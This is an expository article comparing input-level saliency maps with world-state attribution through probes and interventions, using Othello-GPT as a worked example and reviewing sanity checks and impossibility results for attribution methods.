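# Explaining a model's prediction by a decoded world state or by its inputs

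## What does it mean to explain a prediction by inputs or by a world state?

A saliency map is a picture of how much each part of a neural network's input mattered to one of its outputs. For an image classifier, it is usually a heat map over the photograph, brightest at the pixels on which the score for "dog" depends most. For a language model, it is a sentence with the words that mattered more shaded darker. The map displays an attribution, which assigns each variable in a set a number for its contribution to one prediction. When the variables are the raw inputs (pixels, words, moves in a game), the result is an input-level saliency map.

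The variables used to explain a prediction don't have to be the inputs. An input is often a record of some situation, and the right output often depends more directly on the situation than on the record. For example, the transcript of a chess game determines where every piece stands, and the position of the pieces determines whether the next move is legal. Such facts make up the world state. If a network computes something equivalent to the world state on its way from input to output, a researcher can try to decode it from the network's internals and attribute the prediction to its parts, such as the squares of the board. This is world-state attribution. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) introduced a version of it in *Emergent World Representations* for Othello-GPT, a small network that continues transcripts of the board game Othello. They drew each square's attribution score on the game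 board and named the pictures latent saliency maps because the scores come from the network's internal (or latent) variables.

### Networks, probes and interventions

A neural network is a function that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers, using many adjustable numbers called weights. It works in stages called layers. A standard layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function such as max(0, *z*) to each entry (Freeborn, 2026, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*). The vector a layer computes is called an activation. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the outputs better fit a set of examples.

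Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary. The tokens are words or pieces of words in a language model, and moves in Othello-GPT. The transformer computes one activation for each token at each layer, and a mechanism called attention lets the activation at one position depend on the activations at earlier positions.

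The gradient of an output with respect to the input lists how fast the output would rise or fall with a small change to each input number. Many saliency methods use this gradient, whereas training uses gradients with respect to the weights.

Two further tools, probes and interventions, work on activations. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen variable, such as whether a certain board square is empty, from the activations of an already trained network. In an intervention, the researcher changes activations during a run and observes how the output changes. Freeborn points out that people easily confuse what the two can establish. An accurate probe is evidence that the information is present in the activations, but finding out whether the network's behaviour depends on it requires an intervention.

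### Two questions about one prediction

An input-level map is meant to show which inputs mattered to a prediction, while world-state attribution is meant to show which facts about the situation, as the model represents it, mattered.

Explaining a prediction by a world state means using the state as the model represents it. Kenneth Li illustrates this with a parable in his 2023 essay for The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* Two friends play Othello indoors and call out their moves. A crow outside the window, which cannot see the board, listens over many visits and starts calling out its own moves, nearly all of them legal. One day the host finds two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, arranged in a grid that matches the current position. A prankster rearranges the seeds, and the crow then announces a move that is legal only in the rearranged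 position.

To explain that last call, we have to cite the seeds as they lay after the prank, because the discs on the table would give the wrong answer. World-state attribution also concerns the seeds, so it matches an account of the real board only as far as the seeds do. If the model has a square wrong, a map that correctly describes the model can therefore be wrong about the game.

Explaining a prediction by its inputs is the same as explaining it by a world state when the input already contains the world state. For example, if an Othello program takes the board as input, an ordinary saliency map of that program scores board squares. Li and colleagues suggest comparing such maps with the latent saliency maps of Othello-GPT. The two explanations differ when the input is only indirect evidence about the world state.

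### Where the two kinds of map sit in a network

A notation from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, makes the difference precise. There is a world $W$, and an observation function $\alpha$ turns the state of the world into data $X$. The network is a function $f$ from $X$ to outputs $Y$. To speak about its internals, one cuts it in two at some layer:

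$$f = f_2 \circ f_1, \qquad f_1: X \to Z, \qquad f_2: Z \to Y.$$

Here $Z$ is the space of activations at the cut. The first part of the network computes these activations from the data, and the second part computes the output from them.

A world model, on this definition, is a space $M$ with two functions leading into it. One of them, $\varphi_1: W \to M$, maps the full world to a simplified description. The other, $g: Z \to M$, reads the description from the activations, which is the job of a probe. The two have to agree:

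$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha.$$

In words, describing the world directly gives the same description as observing it, running the first part of the network on the observation, and decoding the activations. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner. $W$ is a real living room, $X$ holds the images from the robot's camera, $Y$ holds the commands to its motors, and $M$ is the state of the robot on a simple floor plan.

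Input-level saliency maps score parts of $X$, and world-state attribution scores parts of $M$. For the vacuum cleaner, a saliency map would mark the pixels in the camera image that made the robot turn left, while world-state attribution would score things like the robot's position on the floor plan. Both methods explain the same output.

The definition would be empty without a restriction on $g$, because one could take any function of the activations, call its range $M$, and define $\varphi_1$ as whatever makes the equation true. A very complicated $g$ could also do the modelling itself. Its success would then show that the data held enough information to reconstruct $M$ and that $f_1$ had not destroyed it, which is mostly a fact about the data. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore require that $g$ belong to a class of simple functions chosen in advance, such as linear maps, the value of a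 single neuron, or two-layer networks with a limited number of neurons. They also ask that $\varphi_1$ be simple, and when nobody can describe the world mathematically, they accept a description that a person can reasonably understand.

An older finding shows how simple $g$ can be. In 2017 Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found one neuron whose activation tracked whether the review was positive or negative. In the notation above, $X$ is the review text, $M$ is the writer's sentiment, $\varphi_1$ is a human labeller's judgement, and $g$ only selects that neuron. An input-level map for this network would shade characters, while a world-state attribution would score a single variable, the sentiment.

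In a transformer, a complete $Z$ consists of the activations of all tokens at the chosen layer, because a single token's activation misses information that can reach later layers through the other tokens. However, $g$ may discard all the activations but the last token's. Real networks satisfy the equality only approximately. A network may combine a world model with heuristics that bypass it, in which case scores over $M$ can account for only the share of the prediction that runs through $M$. Whether the network learned $M$ and whether $f_2$ uses it are separate conditions that the equation doesn't settle.

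### Othello and Othello-GPT

Othello is a convenient test case because $W$, $\alpha$ and $M$ are all known exactly. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a move must outflank at least one opposing disc, which means enclosing an unbroken straight row of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The row can be horizontal, vertical or diagonal. All outflanked discs then flip to the mover's colour. Players must pass if they have no legal move and may not pass otherwise. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

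A disc never leaves its square, but its colour can change many times. The transcript does not record these flips, so to know a disc's colour late in the game, one has to follow every flip it has gone through.

Li and colleagues treat each game as a sentence and each move as a word. The vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which already hold discs when the game begins. Othello-GPT receives these tokens only as index numbers, with A4 as the 4th word and H6 as the 58th. The numbering does not encode that C4 lies directly below B4. The tokens also omit the colour of the disc, and because a player sometimes forfeits a turn, the number of moves so far does not always determine whose turn it is. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, stress that the model has no prior information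 about the rules "or even the existence of an underlying board".

The network has 8 layers, and each activation is a vector of 512 numbers. Its weights start out random. At each point in a game, it takes the moves so far, computes a score for each of the 60 tokens, and converts the scores into a probability for every possible next move. Training raises the probability of the move that actually came next. The objective does not directly reward winning or playing legal moves.

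Li and colleagues trained two main versions. The synthetic model learned from 20 million computer-generated games whose moves were legal but otherwise random. The championship model learned from four fifths of a set of about 140,000 expert human games. This difference is useful for checking explanations, because the synthetic model can only learn to predict which moves are legal, while the championship model can also learn from how experts try to win.

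To measure how well the models follow the rules, the researchers took games outside the training set and checked at every step whether each model's most probable move was legal. That move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the synthetic model, 5.17% for the championship model, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

To test whether the synthetic model had memorised its games, the researchers trained another copy on 20 million games from which they had removed every game that opens with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the game tree, but the error rate rose only to 0.02%. The result is evidence against the model recalling whole transcripts, but some positions may not have been new to it, because the same board can arise from different orders of moves.

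The 0.01% figure covers only the top-ranked move. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, used a stricter measure, the total probability that the synthetic model assigns to illegal moves, averaged over 1,000 games. This total stays low for most of the game but grows with the move number and reaches 7.1% at move 58. The two results are compatible, since a model can spread a few per cent over illegal squares while its top-ranked move remains legal. But the rise suggests that whatever the model computes about the board becomes less reliable, or has less influence on the output, towards the end of the game.

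### The position after C5

One short position is enough to set the two kinds of explanation side by side. The notation follows the Othello-GPT paper, with letters for rows from the top and numbers for columns from the left. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, White with discs on D5 and E4. (The Federation's rules swap these colours and accordingly list different opening moves. The two boards are mirror images, so the game is the same.)

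Black opens with C5. The new disc and the black disc on E5 enclose the white disc on D5, which flips. Black now has C5, D4, D5 and E5, and White has only E4. The middle of the board looks like this:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | | *open to White* | Black | *open to White* |
| **D** | | Black | Black | |
| **E** | | White | Black | *open to White* |
| **F** | | | | |

White has three legal moves. C4 outflanks D4, C6 outflanks D5 along the diagonal, and E6 outflanks E5, each with the white disc on E4 at the other end. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), a model trained on random legal games learns to spread its probability evenly over the legal moves. The ideal output here is therefore a probability of one third for each of C4, C6 and E6, and zero for the other 57 tokens.

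When the model predicts C4, the transcript contains only one token, C5, so an input-level map over moves can only attribute the prediction to C5. This is correct, since C5 passed the turn to White and left the disc on E4 unflipped. If Black had opened with E3 instead, E4 would have flipped to black and C4 would be illegal, but if Black had opened with D6, C4 would be just as legal as it is now. The token C5 is connected to the move C4 only through its effect on the board.

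C4 is legal because D4 is black and E4 is white. Flipping either disc would make the move illegal, while flipping C5, D5 or E5 would leave it legal. In the notation of the previous pages, $X$ is one token, $Z$ at any one layer is one vector of 512 numbers, and $M$ is a list of 64 squares, each black, white or empty. The explanation needs only two of those entries, D4 and E4. No token in the transcript could have placed either disc, because D4 and E4 are centre squares and the vocabulary has no tokens for them.

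The explanation so far follows from the rules of Othello, and it would apply to a model that represented the board correctly and relied on that representation. To explain the model itself, Li and colleagues edit its activations until the probe decodes a different state for one square, then measure how far the probability of the move falls.

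## How are input-level saliency maps computed, and what do they leave out?

A score for square D4 or E4 requires access to what the network has computed about the board. Most input-level methods need only the input, one output and a gradient, and some don't need the gradient, so people can apply them to almost any network.

### Slopes, paths and replacements

Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ be the input and $f_c(x)$ the network's score for one output $c$, such as the class "dog" or the move C4. The simplest map is the gradient:

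$$E_{\text{grad}}(x)_i = \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

One backward pass through the network computes every entry of the gradient. A pixel in a colour photograph consists of three numbers, so it gets three slopes. Simonyan and colleagues use this gradient for their image maps and keep the largest of the three absolute values, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

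For a linear function $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$ whatever the input, so every input gets the same map. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of its variable:

$$E_{\text{g}\times\text{i}}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

In the linear case this gives $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$, which add up to the output.

The slopes of a deep network can fluctuate sharply between neighbouring inputs. SmoothGrad averages a map $E$ over $N$ copies of the input, each with its own random noise $g_n$ from a normal distribution:

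$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} E(x + g_n), \qquad g_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline $\bar{x}$, a second input meant to represent the absence of the features, such as a black image. The method averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies it by the distance covered:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x)_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

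The entries of this map always add up to $f_c(x) - f_c(\bar{x})$. This property is called completeness, and it makes the scores look like shares of the prediction.

Occlusion does without slopes. It replaces one part of the input with something else, $r$, and records the change in the output:

$$E_{\text{occ}}(x)_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{i \leftarrow r}).$$

The part can be a patch of an image or a word in a sentence. The method only runs the network on the two versions of the input, so it doesn't need access to gradients, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

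Guided backpropagation alters the backward pass itself. Many networks apply the function ReLU$(z) = \max(0, z)$ after each layer, and an ordinary backward pass lets the gradient through a ReLU only where its input $z$ was positive. Guided backpropagation also sets negative entries of the gradient to zero at that point. If $R^{\text{out}}$ is the signal that reaches a ReLU from the output side, the signal that continues towards the input is

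$$R^{\text{in}} = \mathbf{1}[z > 0]\cdot\mathbf{1}[R^{\text{out}} > 0]\cdot R^{\text{out}}.$$

The resulting map is no longer the slope of $f_c$, and Wang and colleagues point out that it cannot identify negative influences on the output.

Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. Each filter $k$ in the last convolutional layer produces a grid of activations $A_k$, usually much coarser than the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the $n$ cells of each grid to get one weight per filter, and then adds up the weighted grids:

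$$\omega_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A_k(u)}, \qquad E_{\text{CAM}}(u) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \omega_k A_k(u)\Big).$$

The last ReLU keeps only the cells with a positive total. The coarse grid is then enlarged to cover the photograph. Grad-CAM scores activations, each of which depends on a whole patch of pixels.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) defined most of these methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and tested whether the maps change when a network's weights or training labels are randomized.

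### A function that has levelled off

The methods can disagree even about a function of one variable. Take

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

which equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, because a small change to $x$ changes nothing. The output has saturated. Yet $x$ clearly matters in another sense, since the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0.

Adebayo and colleagues describe gradient times input as a possible remedy for saturation, but it doesn't help here, because $2 \times 0 = 0$. SmoothGrad detects the slope only if the noise moves some copies of the input below 1. With $\sigma = 1$ that happens in about 16% of the copies, so the expected score is 0.16, and with $\sigma = 0.3$ it is practically 0. Guided backpropagation gives 0 at every $x$, even where the true slope is 1, because the minus sign in front of the ReLU makes the backward signal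 negative there and the method sets negative signals to 0.

Integrated gradients with baseline 0 follows the line from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 along the first half and 0 along the second, so

$$E_{\text{IG}} = (2 - 0)\int_0^1 f'(2\alpha)\,d\alpha = 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = 1,$$

which is exactly $f(2) - f(0)$. Occlusion with $r = 0$ also gives 1. With a baseline of 1 instead of 0, both methods give 0.

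All of these numbers are calculated correctly. The output rises by 1 between 0 and 2 but doesn't change between 1 and 2, so a score depends on which comparison the method makes. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many disagreements between methods to the choice of reference, the path from it to the input, the range of perturbations, or the meaning of "absent". They recommend publishing these choices with any heatmap. This seems right, though for most networks nobody can say in advance which choice is correct.

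### Words enter as vectors

A token can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can, so gradient methods for language models work on each token's embedding, the vector the model first looks up for it. In Othello-GPT, the embedding of the token C5 has 512 numbers, so the gradient for that one move has 512 entries.

Researchers combine the gradient's entries into one score per token, either by taking the gradient's length, $\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f \rVert_2$, or by taking its dot product with the embedding. The length is never negative, so only the dot product can show whether the token raised or lowered the output. Both scores describe the effect of tiny changes to the embedding. Such changes practically never produce another token's embedding, so the scores describe inputs that the network will practically never receive.

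Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline embedding, which represents an absent word, to the real one. It isn't obvious what that baseline should be. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) tried the usual choice, all zeros, on a language model. Inputs near the zero vector are unlike anything in training, and the gradients there are large, so this meaningless part of the path dominated the integral. In the paper's example, the map gave far too much weight to the earliest tokens and obscured "Columbia", the word that decided the meaning.

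*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by using a model trained to fill in masked words at any position. The model's mask token stands for missing information because training used it that way. Models that only predict the next token, such as Othello-GPT, have no such trained baseline. Othello-GPT's 60 tokens all stand for moves.

Occlusion can replace a token with another real token, but the model may still never have been trained on the resulting sequence. This happens easily in Othello because changing an early move can make later moves in the transcript illegal.

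### The word and the vector at its position

Some saliency maps for transformers score the activations or attention weights at a later layer, then colour the word at the same position. This is risky because attention moves information between positions. The vector at the position of "bank" starts as the embedding of "bank", but a few layers later it also contains information from words such as "river" or "loan". Because of this mixing, which researchers call contextualisation, a score for the vector doesn't measure the importance of the word "bank" alone.

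In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how strong the mixing is in BERT, a 12-layer transformer that processes all the words of a text together. They ran 408 examples (21,723 tokens) through it and examined the vector $e_j^l$ at each position $j$ and layer $l$.

To test whether that vector still identifies its word, researchers trained a linear map from the vectors back to the input embeddings and looked for the nearest token in the same example. Even at the last layer, this recovered the right token 93% of the time.

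Another experiment measured how much each input token $i$ contributes to the vector at position $j$, as a share of the gradient lengths of all tokens:

$$c_{i,j}^l = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_i \rVert_2}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_k \rVert_2}.$$

| Layer | Median share of the token at the same position | Positions where another token has the largest share |
|---|---|---|
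| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

The results of the two experiments are compatible, because a vector can keep enough information about its word to identify it while depending mostly on the other words. An average example has 58 tokens, so an equal share would be 1.7%, and 10.7% is still a lot for a single token. The shares are computed from gradients, so they would understate the influence of a token whose effect has saturated. The figures are best taken as measures of sensitivity, and they hold for one model.

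The same paper gives a separate reason to distrust attention weights as a saliency map. When a text has more tokens than an attention head has dimensions (64 in BERT), infinitely many sets of weights produce exactly the same output. A heatmap of the weights then partly shows differences that have no effect on the output.

A gradient taken back to the input embeddings avoids this confusion, since each embedding belongs to one token. But a related problem arises when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the sentences it has written become part of its input and carry information from the question. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces the credit for each generated sentence back to the prompt through the sentences in between. On two datasets, with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, this method beat direct attribution in all 40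 comparisons, by 11% on average. The test deleted highly scored sentences and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell.

Contextualisation complicates input-level saliency for Othello-GPT, but the vector at the latest move could not represent the whole board without it, because attention has to bring together information from all the earlier moves.

### What may one conclude from a score?

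A complete method can give a feature a score of zero even when small changes to the feature would change the prediction. Take $k(x) = |x - 1|$ at $x = 2$ with baseline 0. Since $k(2) = k(0) = 1$, every complete method has to give $x$ a score of 0, although the output changes one for one with $x$. The saturated function is the reverse case, with a score of 1 and no response to small changes, so the score doesn't measure sensitivity to small changes.

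Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this failure is general. Their result concerns methods with two properties. A method $\Phi$ is complete if its scores for an input $x$ and a distribution of baselines $\mu$ satisfy

$$\sum_j \Phi(f, \mu, x)_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X).$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, every feature gets the same score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

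Integrated gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, a widely used method from game theory, which considers every set $S$ of other features and averages the effect of adding feature $j$ to it:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big).$$

Here $v(S)$ is the average output when the features in $S$ keep their values and the rest vary according to the baseline distribution.

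The theorem imagines a user who wants to know how the output depends on feature $j$ within a distance $\delta$ of its present value. She has two hypotheses, $g^{(0)}$ and $g^{(1)}$, for instance that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. She may use the scores in any way she likes to choose between them. There are two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline gives some weight to values outside the interval she asks about. An all-black image usually qualifies.
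- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain every function that follows a given behaviour inside the interval and continues outside it in two linear pieces. Ordinary ReLU networks can represent such functions.

Specificity is the user's lowest chance, over all models that behave like $g^{(0)}$, of correctly keeping that hypothesis. Sensitivity is her lowest chance, over all models that behave like $g^{(1)}$, of correctly switching to the other. For every complete and linear method,

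$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

She can reach equality without looking at the map, by switching with a fixed probability, so in the worst case the map is no more useful than choosing at random.

The proof builds a model that depends only on feature $j$. Linearity reduces the problem to that single feature, and completeness makes its score equal the output minus the baseline average. Part of that average comes from outside the interval the user asked about. So for any behaviour inside the interval, one can change the function outside it to give the score any value.

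Bilodeau and colleagues studied models that were not chosen as worst cases. For a simple family of functions, $ax^n - x$ with random $a$, they prove that under certain baselines the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and used each method to predict either whether raising a feature would raise the output more than lowering it, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. However, the image test evaluated single pixels, and few people read a heatmap one pixel at a time.

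The theorem does not apply when the model is linear, or when the user has enough other knowledge to narrow down the class of models. Plain gradients can still be used to answer questions about sufficiently small changes to the input. The theorem also doesn't show that attribution methods must disagree with each other, although Sarpong and Commey summarise it that way. A complete score is a correct answer to the different question of how the prediction compares with the baseline.

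There is also a reliable alternative, which is to change the feature and run the model again. If the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, $n$ random trials detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ within distance $\delta$ with probability

$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n,$$

and without false alarms. For $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five trials already give 92%. The cost explodes when features vary together, and ten features need roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%.

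Later work has mostly extended the negative results. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether an explanation reduces the complexity of the set of models that remain possible. If all we know is that the model is differentiable, a gradient at one point does not. Gradients can still work well for small changes, but how small a change has to be depends on how fast the slope varies, which the gradient doesn't show. Gradients do become informative if the developer guarantees a limit on slopes and curvature, or guarantees that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input. Ordinary heatmaps come with neither guarantee.

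Correlated features can also make importance rankings unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that when two correlated features are equally important, equally accurate models can rank either one higher. In simulations, the order flipped about half the time. It never flipped when one feature had three times the weight of the other, so the instability affects features that are nearly tied in importance.

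*Explainable AI needs formalization* argues that many popular methods give non-zero scores to variables with no statistical link to the target. For instance, if $x_1$ is a signal plus noise and $x_2$ is the noise alone, a good model predicts the signal by computing $x_1 - x_2$, so the gradient for $x_2$ is $-1$. This score correctly describes how the model uses $x_2$, and is misleading only if it is taken to mean that $x_2$ itself carries information about the signal.

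### Tests on language models

There is no correct token map to compare against, so researchers usually evaluate a map by removing or keeping the highly scored tokens and observing how the output changes. One popular version keeps each token with a probability equal to its score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this version is flawed because it keeps more of the text for methods that give higher scores overall, and the output then stays closer to the original whether or not the scores picked out the right words.

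To correct for this, they raised every method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods kept the same expected share of the text. On Llama and Mistral models, their own gradient-based method then did well when the test removed the important words, but no method was consistently best when the test kept only those words. Researchers still seem to lack a reliable default method, and some earlier rankings seem to have partly reflected how many words each method kept.

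*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examines whether input maps help explain a model's mistakes, and finds that they sometimes do. In one example from an instruction-following benchmark, the word "comma" in the prompt was essential. The map for Qwen3-4B gave that word a clearly negative score, consistent with correct behaviour, while the map for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, which failed the task, did not. In other cases the input map showed nothing, and only a graph of contributions between internal activations revealed the cause. Many errors in mathematics problems remained unexplained even with such a graph.

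Most of these are small open models, although Huang and Chan also tested a Llama model with 70 billion weights, and the maps may do better or worse on the largest systems. Whatever the model's size, deletion tests can establish that a map has found the right tokens, but not whether tokens are the right things to score.

### A map with one entry

The position after C5 shows what is missing even from a perfectly accurate input-level map. The map for the prediction C4 has only one entry, the score of C5. For a model with ideal outputs, the value of that entry depends on the opening we compare C5 with:

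| Black's opening | D4 | D5 | E4 | White's legal moves | Ideal probability of C4 | Score of C5 when this opening replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | black | black | white | C4, C6, E6 | 1/3 | |
| D6 | black | black | white | C4, C6, E6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| E3 | black | white | black | D3, F3, F5 | 0 | 1/3 |
| F4 | black | white | black | D3, F3, F5 | 0 | 1/3 |

The score of C5 is 0 or 1/3, depending on the replacement. With all four openings as an equally weighted baseline, SHAP gives $1/3 - 1/6 = 1/6$. Each score is correct relative to its comparison. The map has only one entry here, so under a complete method that entry must equal the output minus the baseline output. This difference can be computed without a saliency method.

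None of the scores is for D4 or E4, the two discs that make C4 legal. Someone who knows Othello could compare the four openings and infer that E4 probably matters, but they would be relying on their own knowledge of the board. Even then, the openings can't show whether E4 or D5 is the disc that matters, because E4 is white exactly when D5 is black. They also can't show what happens to C4 when D4 changes colour, because D4 is black after every legal opening.

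Longer transcripts give longer maps, and the state of D4 does vary across them, but the scores are still assigned to moves rather than to squares. One move can flip several discs, and several moves can flip the same disc, so the effect of a single square is spread across the transcript and mixed with the effects of other squares.

*Signal or noise?*, a study of electrocardiogram classifiers, describes a similar problem in cardiology. A heatmap may highlight the T-wave, a bump late in each heartbeat, without showing whether the relevant property is its height, its shape or its distance from an earlier part of the beat. The study also trained networks on the same data from different random starting points. The networks all performed well, but their maps correlated at only 0.52 on average.

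Sometimes describing the input in other variables is enough. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) scores wavelet coefficients, which record the fine, medium and coarse structure at each place in an image. Its maps for an elephant separate the texture of the skin from the outline of the trunk, where a pixel map would only mark the trunk. This works because the coefficients determine the image exactly, so one can change a coefficient, rebuild the image and run the network on it.

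This isn't possible with the Othello board. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so a position doesn't determine a transcript, and no transcript produces the position after C5 with only D4 recoloured. Changing a variable and running the model again is the dependable way to learn what the model does with that variable. For D4, the change has to happen in the activations, after the network has processed C5.

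## Do input-level saliency maps depend on what the model has learned?

Some popular methods produce saliency maps that barely change when the network loses what it has learned, even though every formula for a saliency map contains the network's output or its gradient. Adebayo and colleagues showed this with two randomisation tests. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and recomputed the map for the same image. In the label test, they trained another network on the same images with shuffled labels and compared its maps with the original network's.

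A map that stays the same in the weight test can't help anyone find a fault in a model, because an untrained model produces the same map. If the map doesn't change in the label test, it can't explain how the model connects images with labels. The paper's example is a set of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. An explanation that looks the same whether the model was trained on the random diagnoses or the real ones doesn't explain anything about the diagnosis. Neither test requires knowing what the correct map looks like.

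### How the tests work

The weight test has two forms. In cascading randomisation, the researchers reset the layers cumulatively, starting with the one nearest the output, and computed the map after each reset until the whole network was random. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, with one step for each block of layers. In independent randomisation, they reset a single layer and kept the trained weights everywhere else, to see which layers a map depends on. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

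They repeated the weight test on smaller convolutional and fully connected networks that classified handwritten digits (MNIST) or small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They ran the label test only on these smaller networks. A network with enough weights can memorise shuffled labels, and theirs reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones.

The paper uses four measures of how similar two maps are:

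- Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels, from the most negative score to the most positive.
- The same correlation on absolute values ignores whether a pixel raised or lowered the output.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the mean, the spread and the pattern of small patches.
- The HOG measure correlates the directions of local edges in the two maps.

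To calibrate the measures, the researchers compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs to random noise. The average similarity was within 0.005 of zero on all four measures, so a value well above zero means that part of the original map remains.

### Which methods passed?

The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests, so these methods passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. In the weight test, these two methods gave practically the same maps no matter how much of the network was randomized. In the label test, the guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have mistaken them for a real explanation.

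The paper's appendix includes a network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray. The network's guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of the same network with completely random weights.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still recognisable after the researchers had randomised several blocks of Inception v3. The maps also remained similar to the originals by SSIM, the HOG measure and the rank correlation of absolute values. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The maps still marked the same pixels, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, had become arbitrary.

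People often overstate these results. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) summarises them as showing that most gradient-based methods can be seen as edge detectors, although the plain gradient passed. The confusion may come from an earlier workshop paper by some of the researchers who produced these results, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which made the broad claim that trained and random networks produce similar explanations, both visually and numerically.

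Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure. On SSIM with Inception v3, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth. The paper sets no threshold for how much a map has to change, so "passed" is a judgement based on several measures and on how the maps look.

### Edges without a trained model

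An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It uses no model and no training data, yet its output closely resembles some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. When Adebayo and colleagues blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges, the guided backpropagation map stayed much the same. They warn of confirmation bias, since a viewer who sees the outline of a dog next to the label "dog" will readily accept the outline as the reason for the label.

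A network with a single convolutional layer shows how edges can get into a map without any training. It slides one 3×3 filter $w$ over a grey image $x$, applies ReLU at every position, and adds up the results:

$$l(x) = \sum_{i,j} \text{ReLU}\big((w * x)_{ij}\big).$$

Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's result is at least zero and 0 elsewhere. The gradient at a pixel is then

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}.$$

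For a given filter, the gradient depends on the image only through nine on/off values around the pixel. In a uniform area, all nine are the same for every pixel, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge, some of them can switch, which changes the gradient.

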